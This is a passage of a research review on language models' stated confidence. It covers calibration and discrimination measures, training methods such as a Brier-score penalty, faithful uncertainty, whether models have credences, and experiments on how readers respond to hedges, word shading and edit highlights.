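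Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating reflects a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The evidence for a separate source is good, but that source didn't make the rating more accurate than the token probabilities. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Some of the additional variation in the ratings could come from influences unrelated to correctness, such as a tendency to give higher ratings on certain subjects.

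The rating is also only a summary, so a user who reads "almost certain" after "Canberra" doesn't learn which facts or associations made the model favour that answer. The experiments didn't try to identify them.

### Small models that are nearly always certain

Gemma 3 27B used both ends of its scale, though it favoured the high end. Smaller models often state almost the same confidence for every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It got 57.2% right but reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance. Cacioli had earlier found that other post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time.

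Better information was available inside the network. The entropy of the distribution over the first token had an AUROC of 0.701. Cacioli also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal numbers. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and the token. As with the regressions on small networks, the probe results show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Cacioli cites work by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal direction related to calibration is at right angles to the one related to stated confidence, so moving along one would not change the model's position along the other.

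In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They asked two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct one. They concentrated on cases where the model favored a high rating much more strongly after its own wrong answer than after the correct one.

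They measured that preference as the average logit of six high ratings (70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (0 to 30). They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two conversations. 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of that difference. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The components with the largest direct effects were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

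Zhao and colleagues then adjusted ten of these components while the models rated their answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. These are large improvements, but lowering every confidence rating to about the model's average accuracy would also produce a small error.

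A second measure, the Brier score, helps to check for this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and both calibration and discrimination affect them. When the researchers raised the strength of the adjustment from 0.5 to 0.6, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration had improved, the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

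### How much the wording of the request matters

Larger and newer models can do much better than these small ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer trivia questions and state their confidence in the same response. They corrected errors in the answer key and dropped a disputed question, which left 99 questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, with calibration errors of only 0.029 and 0.048. However, DeepSeek made just nine mistakes and Claude eight, so a few different answers could change these results considerably.

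The figures also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they showed DeepSeek its answer in a separate request and asked for the probability that it was correct, its average confidence was 77.6%, although 90.9% of its answers were right. Its calibration error rose to 0.133.

The researchers then kept each answer fixed and reworded the separate request for the model's confidence in two ways. One version asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability that it was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100%. A consistent model would give the same result each time, but the figures moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the wording.

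A shift of that size can change what an app does. If an app shows answers rated at 80% or more and has a person check the rest, a drop from 83% to 76% means the same answer gets checked instead of shown. In the experiment, rewording moved between 4% and 9% of answers across the 80% threshold. Claude's figures may have varied partly by chance, since the service didn't let the researchers set its temperature. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, which removes most random variation, but still showed the largest shift. An app's developers would therefore need to test calibration with the exact wording the app uses.

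### Training a model to report its chances

Ordinary training on text gives a model no direct reason to write "60%" when it has a 60% chance of being right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, supply one with a penalty based on the Brier score. The model answers a question and writes a confidence from 0 to 100. The training program then checks the answer and computes

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

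Here $q_i$ is the probability the model assigns to writing the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The penalty is the squared error of each possible number, weighted by $q_i$.

A model might write "90" with a probability of 0.7, "60" with 0.2 and "20" with 0.1. If its answer is wrong, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.64. If the answer is right, the expected penalty is about 0.10. High figures therefore add little to the penalty when the answer is right and much more when it is wrong.

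Now let the model face many questions that it can't tell apart, and on which it is right 60% of the time. Always writing the same confidence $c$ gives an average penalty of

$$0.6(1-c)^2+0.4c^2=0.24+(c-0.6)^2$$

The penalty is 0.33 for a confidence of 90%, 0.40 for 20%, and 0.24, the minimum, for 60%. The model's current mix of figures gives a penalty of 0.32. It can reduce this only by moving probability towards "60", and the penalty is lowest when it writes "60" every time. Li and colleagues proved that, in general, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

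In this ideal case, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the token "60", which expresses a confidence of 60%. Only the meaning of the number indicates how likely the answer is to be right, not the token's probability.

Training requires an answer key but no examples of correct confidence figures. Li and colleagues trained three small post-trained models on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several facts. They tested them on further questions from the same set and on four other sets, which covered school maths, trivia, questions with unstated steps, and popular misconceptions. The table shows expected calibration errors before and after training:

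| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the other four sets | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.439 → 0.188 |

The improvement carried over to new kinds of question but was much smaller there. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on HotpotQA. Training also raised the AUROC for all three models, so it did more than lower every stated confidence. The benefit extended to ratings of "high", "medium" and "low", although the models had trained only on numerical ratings.

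The wrong training examples can eliminate the benefit. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, and set the target confidence for each question by how many answers were right. The preregistered plan used only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were then close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt. Training lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509.

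Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. But the trained model almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95%. The two figures helped to identify mistakes, but each was about 17 or 18 percentage points too extreme. The share of right answers also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

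### Truthful about itself but wrong about the world

These training methods reward a model for matching its confidence to an answer key. Yona and colleagues propose a different target, faithful uncertainty, meaning that how sure a model sounds should match its semantic confidence, or how consistently it would give the same answer. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give that answer again, whether or not the answer is correct, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

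An example with 100 questions shows the difference from calibration. On 50 questions, the model gives the same answer every time it is sampled, and 45 of these answers are right. On the other 50, only half of its samples agree with the answer it gives, and 25 of these answers are right. Overall, it gets 70% right.

| What the model states | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | Yes | No |
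| 100% for consistent answers, 50% for the others | No, 10 points too high on consistent answers | Yes |
| 90% for consistent answers, 50% for the others | Yes | Nearly |

The model in the second row describes its own behaviour accurately, yet five of the answers it gives with complete confidence are wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", as when a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and says it is certain. They intend faithful uncertainty to address the other errors, where the model's answers vary.

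They consider the goal achievable because everything it requires is inside the model. A model with a semantic confidence of 0.6 has to detect that state and word its answer accordingly, but it doesn't need information about whether answers in that state are right 60% of the time. Researchers can also check the wording without an answer key, by sampling more answers. Kumaran's results give the idea some support by showing that an internal signal can influence the stated figure, but they don't show that this signal measures how consistent the model's answers would be.

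Training for faithfulness is still difficult. Hedged example answers go out of date as the model learns, because "I'm not sure" becomes false once the model reliably gives one answer. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names something obscure, without using any internal signal of doubt. As with the coin toss and "kichwa", a single number doesn't distinguish between kinds of doubt, so the model also needs to choose between wordings such as "it depends on what you meant" and "I don't remember".

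Results from Meyer and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about using consistency as the target for stated confidence. They compared stated confidence with the share of three further samples that gave the same answer. For detecting mistakes, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, while agreement among samples had only 0.765 and 0.790. All three samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Three samples give only a crude estimate of consistency, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, making these models' stated confidence match their consistency could have made it less useful for finding mistakes.

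Yona and colleagues also answer two practical objections. The first is that this work would distract from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that both are needed, since any model will have gaps. The second is that users prefer decisive answers, to which they reply that a model can limit its hedge to one doubtful date or line of code. How readers respond to hedged answers is a separate question that experiments can test. Faithful uncertainty could also help a model with access to a search engine, because low confidence in an answer is a reason to look it up.

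### Whether a language model has degrees of belief

Calling a figure the model's "own" confidence assumes that the model has some confidence to state. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about whether such terms apply to language models.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who describe a model as 75% confident generally mean it literally. They reject the alternative that the phrase is shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and not only in which token comes next. Their reply to the suggestion that researchers only want useful numbers, whatever lies behind them, is that many of these researchers say they want honest models,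 and explicitly distinguish an honest model from one that imitates a well-calibrated speaker.

This argument depends on what researchers say they are trying to do, so it won't apply to everyone. Keeling and Street accept that some researchers may speak loosely. A developer who uses the ConfTuner penalty to make an app safer can succeed without taking a position on whether the model has beliefs.

Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. These credences would be real internal states that help cause behaviour, as a person's doubt about the weather helps explain why they take an umbrella. A model could have such states only if they depend on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence, because training on human text would lead it to write them whether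 or not it had credences.

They find an argument from what models can do more promising. If a model can follow directions through a described maze and then describe the layout, the best explanation might be that it has degrees of confidence about the maze. But it might also have learned patterns in text that produce the same replies. Probes that predict whether a statement is true show that a model's internal numbers contain information about truth, but they don't show that the model represents that information as a belief, or in degrees.

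Kumaran and colleagues' experiments add evidence that Keeling and Street didn't have. The signal at the line break comes in degrees, and changing it changes what the model reports, whereas a probe only reads information. This is closer to what a credence would have to be. But a person's credence affects many kinds of behaviour, including bets, plans and further questions, and these experiments measured only the rating. Kumaran and colleagues mention later work that links the same position to error detection, which would give the signal a wider role.

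Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that the usual methods may fail to measure models' credences, even if models have them. A model's stated confidence is sampled from several figures it could have written, so any one report may be inaccurate. They consider the reply that people's reports also vary, and that the average of many reports could still be informative. Sampling more figures would not have helped with Gemma 3 4B, though, because its most probable figure was near the maximum for almost every question.

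Counting how often a model repeats an answer has a different weakness, because the count depends on the temperature and other sampling settings. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and drawing from the full distribution. Anthropic's interface comes close to imposing these conditions on its newer models. It rejects temperatures below 1, treats higher ones as 1, and draws from the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the distribution. Keeling and Street see no established mechanism that would make the spread of answers track a credence, even with suitable settings.

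Token probabilities avoid the problem of random draws, but they apply to pieces of text, not propositions. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 after a statement about *Fight Club*, we still need evidence that this number measures belief in the statement. Like the preference for "heads", it could partly reflect how often people write "True".

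## Readers who judge an answer by its wording

Whether or not a model has degrees of belief, its users judge for themselves how likely its answer is to be right. In an ordinary chat they see no token probabilities and usually no percentage, so they have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people do this.

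### Two gaps between readers and models

The study compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and their confidence was the probability they gave the letter they chose. GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions in a few words. In a separate request, it judged whether its answer was true or false, and its confidence was the probability it gave "true".

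The two main experiments had 301 participants, all living in the United States, 122 of them in the first. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and an explanation in its usual style, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The readers' estimates were also further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' own confidence was, a difference known as the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how many answers were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at spotting errors in answers about it.

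The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence would range from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. On a broader sample of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 85% of the time. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident in this experiment. That expectation doesn't explain the discrimination gap, since it would raise the estimates for both right and wrong answers.

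### Longer explanations and explanations written to order

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in a long explanation, a short one, or a single sentence with no reasons. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

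Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them find errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was.

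The prompt in this experiment gave the model its answer and told it to explain why it was sure, or why it was not, so the explanations were not evidence of how the model had reached that answer. One question asked what two carts have in common after one runs into the other and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity. It cited the conservation of momentum when told to be sure, but when told to be unsure it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. One short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different answer as correct.

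### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" explanations where it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" explanations where it was above 75%. They discarded the other ratings, and chose separate cut-offs for the other two models.

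| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers with usual wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, readers with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers with usual wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

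Matching narrowed both gaps for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than with the usual wording. No participant used a model whose wording consistently followed its confidence, which is a more basic limitation. People might trust such wording more once they had seen it work, or they might stop noticing it.

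Matched wording improved participants' judgements of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to pick the right option even when they had good reason to doubt the model's choice, so a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

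The three models came out between 2022 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the models people use in late 2026. The findings about readers may stay valid longer, although many people now have far more experience with chatbots.

### What "likely" and "fairly sure" mean to readers

Three levels of certainty are easy to put in order, but people use many more phrases than that and attach different numbers to them. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such phrases in medical information. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 84%, "likely" 72%, "possible" 43% and "unlikely" 18%. But individual readings of "very likely" ranged from 20% to 100%, and those of "unlikely" from 0% to 85%. So "unlikely" may mean a higher chance to one patient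 than "very likely" means to another.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found that each person reads a given probability word fairly consistently and that most of the variation is between people, though other studies dispute this. Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66% to 100% for the UN's climate panel, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO.

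Publishing definitions of phrases like "very unlikely" doesn't help much if readers have to look them up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one by dividing the part the two share by the total span they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the standard says 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 of 19 points, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up note did not substantially improve the overlap.

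Phrases about the speaker's own certainty cause similar trouble. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase. The rate was 88% for "I'm sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. If so, the gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" is only four judgements and could easily be chance, but the drop to 4% is far too large to be chance.

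Language models rank these words in much the same order as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions. The models' numbers were close to the human averages but usually somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

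A model that defines "likely" correctly may still use it for the wrong answers, so readers need to know how often the model is right when it writes the word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected average human interpretations of 115 phrases and used them to score the wording of answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where they did worse than chance.

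Duan and colleagues then had an algorithm learn a separate value for each phrase by minimising the cross-entropy on answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose 100 of a model's answers each contain "probably" and no other such phrase, and 90 of them are right. As with the hundred scribbles, the cross-entropy is lowest when the value equals the frequency of right answers, so "probably" gets 0.9, although people usually read it as about 70%. Because some phrases are rare, the algorithm also pulls the values of similar phrases together. The result is a dictionary for one model, and readers would still interpret the phrases in their own way unless the app translated them.

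### Confident wording in other languages

Speech customs and the effect of a hedge both differ between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, including in each answer a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. They then recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in both their languages, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

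| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded replies that readers relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| The two rates multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row estimates how often a reader would accept a wrong answer when GPT-4o words its answer strongly. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and the calculation assumes people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers.

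GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, as is customary in the language, compared with about 4% of its English answers. This does not necessarily make it safer for Japanese speakers, who relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers take them as less of a warning. If models started hedging everything in English, English readers might learn to ignore hedges too.

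### Whether models should simply hedge more

Readers trust wrong answers too much, but making models sound equally less sure of every answer wouldn't help readers tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a hedge on every answer lowers each reader's estimate of the chance that it is correct by 20 percentage points. An overconfident reader's estimates would then be closer to the model's accuracy on average. But the order of the estimates would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, so the reader would be no better at choosing which answers to check.

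An earlier experiment tested hedges that were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, which they could research online. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One of these groups saw no hedges. For two others, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

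People who saw no hedges agreed with the system 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges reduced agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed 77.6% of the time and got 67.9% right, and neither figure differed significantly from the results without hedges. People without the AI got 74.2% right, about the same as those who saw first-person hedges.

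The first-person hedges may have worked partly by making people distrust the system as a whole. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group reached the right answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. The group that saw impersonal hedges showed no such difference. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future.

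These random hedges helped because the system was wrong half the time and people could check its answers. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and a hedge on a right answer lowered it by 3.0. If the system is right on a share $a$ of questions, and people react in the same way, hedging every answer changes their accuracy by

$$8.4(1-a)-3.0a=8.4-11.4a$$

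percentage points. This is positive only if the system is right less than 74% of the time. For a system that is right 90% of the time, hedging everything would cost people about 2 points. With impersonal hedges, the break-even point is 57% and the cost at 90% is 9 points. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so these thresholds are only approximate.

A newer experiment shows that the placement of hedges matters a great deal. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI system picks one and places it on a board that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were right.

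| What readers saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model reported more uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, readers could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because readers could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Adding hedges only to wrong moves worked about as well as showing the board, but the researchers needed the correct answers to know which moves to hedge.

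A real system would have to use its own signal of uncertainty, and here that signal was poor. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a probability for every available piece and added a hedge when the entropy was high. Of the 42 moves flagged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% error rate across all moves. Readers accepted the 13 right moves with a needless hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% for readers who saw only the description. Overall, readers who saw these hedges were no better, and possibly worse, at telling right moves from wrong ones than readers who saw no hedges.

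The problem persisted when Poelitz and colleagues replayed the exchanges with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Across the three models, entropy separated wrong moves from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Hedging whenever entropy was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

The models' stated confidence can be a much better signal on other tasks, such as the trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used, and hedges based on it would be far better placed there. Faithful uncertainty would instead base the wording on how consistent the model's answers are, which helps readers find errors only where the answers that vary are also more likely to be wrong.

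## Uncertainty shown by word, by step and by answer

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" usually covers a whole answer, but a long answer may contain ten facts, only one of them wrong. An app could narrow the warning by scoring each step of the argument or shading doubtful words, much as some speech recognisers mark them in transcripts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether such detail helps people who use a language model to answer medical questions.

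### One answer with three kinds of score

The 192 participants lived in the United States and had used language models before, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of these answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that the US drug regulator, the FDA, has approved spironolactone for treating acne. Participants could follow links below the answer or search the web before they decided.

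Everyone saw the same text. One group of 48 people saw no scores, and three other groups of 48 each saw a different display:

- One score for the whole answer. The researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty, from 0% to 100%, and showed the figure with a red bar below the text.
- A score for each step. The model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and stated an uncertainty for each. A further calculation adjusted these figures, and participants saw them in a diagram of linked boxes.
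- Shaded words. The researchers turned the model's token probabilities into an uncertainty for each word and shaded the words in red, darker for higher uncertainty. Participants could hover over a word to see its figure, or set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stood out.

For a word made of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the uncertainty was

$$u = 1-\left(p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

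Averaging token scores across a word, as some speech recognisers do, can mask one doubtful token. If the three tokens of a drug's name have probabilities of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.98, their geometric mean gives the name an uncertainty of only 27%, although the middle token's uncertainty is 60%.

The three displays measure different things. The single score is the model's stated confidence, inverted, so it refers to whether the answer is right. A step score refers to one argument, which can be sound even when the conclusion is false. For example, one answer called blood clots a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill, because its oestrogen raises the risk of them. The oestrogen does raise the risk, but clots are still uncommon among people who take the pill, so the answer was wrong. A word's score refers only to the chance of that word, given the words before it. The researchers reviewed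 the displays to avoid obvious contradictions between them, so people using such scores in practice would probably see more.

### What the displays changed

| Display | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answers right | Confidence in own answers, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67% | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 66% | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
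| Step scores | 67% | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73% | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

Shaded words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The rise was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the shading didn't help people tell them apart. Another analysis in the same paper gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%. The overall rise was only moderately significant, and the researchers compared the groups on about a dozen measures, so it could be due to chance.

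As with hedging every answer, the effect on people's accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Here the gains and losses cancelled out, but if the model had been right 90% of the time, the same reaction would have raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Anything else that made people trust the model more, such as a slogan, would have had the same effect.

Step scores had a larger effect, reducing how often people checked. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the model any more often. One participant saw no need to check because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information". People shown step scores searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Some of the links were broken or irrelevant, so skipping them wasn't always a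 loss.

The single score had no reliable effect on agreement or on how much people checked overall but, like the step scores, it lowered their confidence in their own answers. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no reliable differences.

### Why accuracy did not improve

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were overconfident and the questions too hard. Overconfidence doesn't explain the results for the single score very well. The displayed uncertainties were 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. In 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have been right on five of these seven questions, or 71%, while the people who saw the scores were right 62% of the time. Seven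 questions are too few to establish how good the scores were, but people seem to have made little use of the scores.

Participants may not have known what the figure meant. One complained of not understanding "how the certainty was determined". A bar labelled "Uncertainty: 87%" is also easy to misread as 87% certainty. If some people read it that way, they would have agreed more with wrong answers and less with right ones. The table shows differences in that direction, though they may be due to chance.

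The difficulty of the questions probably mattered too, because a warning can't help someone who looks for the right answer and doesn't find it. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

The displays also looked very different. One was a bar, one was a diagram that repeated the arguments and sometimes added counterarguments, and one was a page of coloured text. The researchers argue that each kind of score needs its own design, which is reasonable for a test of realistic products. But the drop in link-clicking could then come from the diagram rather than the numbers in it. Showing the same diagram without the numbers would separate the two effects.

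### Why a shaded word misleads

The false answer about spironolactone begins "Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne". Suppose that after "Spironolactone is", the model gives "an" a probability of 0.55 and "not" 0.45. All the uncertainty about the claim is in that choice, so the display shades "an". The rest of the phrase is then easy to predict because the question contains it. "FDA-approved" might have a probability of 0.97 and stay almost white, although it is the false part of the sentence.

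The next words are "as it effectively reduces androgen levels". The model could have left out "effectively" or written "helps to reduce" instead, so "effectively" might have a probability of 0.2 and appear in dark red. A reader would then see a strong warning on a choice of style, a faint one on "an", and none on the regulator's name. The entropy map of a maths solution has the same problem.

Shading could also reassure people. Most words in fluent text are easy to predict from the words before them, so most of a shaded page stays pale even if the central claim is false. Readers may take the pale areas as a sign that the text is correct. This would explain the rise in agreement, but the experiment didn't test it. Some participants used the shading as an "attention guide", and others called it "visual noise".

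### Marking what people would change

Computer code offers a clearer test, because a program either works or doesn't. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared token probability with the chance that programmers will have to edit a token, which is closer to what they want to know. Thirty programmers worked on three small tasks, with up to ten minutes for each, starting from faulty code by Codex, a 2022 model from OpenAI.

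The researchers had estimated the chance of an edit by asking nine other programmers to correct the same code, with six working on each task. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. For comparison, they highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a threshold that marked about the same amount of text.

Token probability and the edit method highlighted different parts of the code. In one task, the instructions asked for a function named "isUgly" and Codex called it "is_ugly", so the tests couldn't find it. Token probability didn't highlight the wrong name, but it did highlight "def", the word that begins a function in Python. In another task, the code added an extra zero to every result. The edit method highlighted only that zero, while token probability highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return". Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a new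 variable can have many suitable names, so any one of them will have a low probability even when nothing is wrong.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | High chance of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | not rated | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People worked faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed were not significant. The edit highlights also changed where people made edits. Programmers kept 35% of the tokens that the edit method marked, compared with 54% of the same tokens when they had no highlights. They largely ignored the probability highlights, keeping 74% of the tokens marked for low probability, compared with 77% without highlights.

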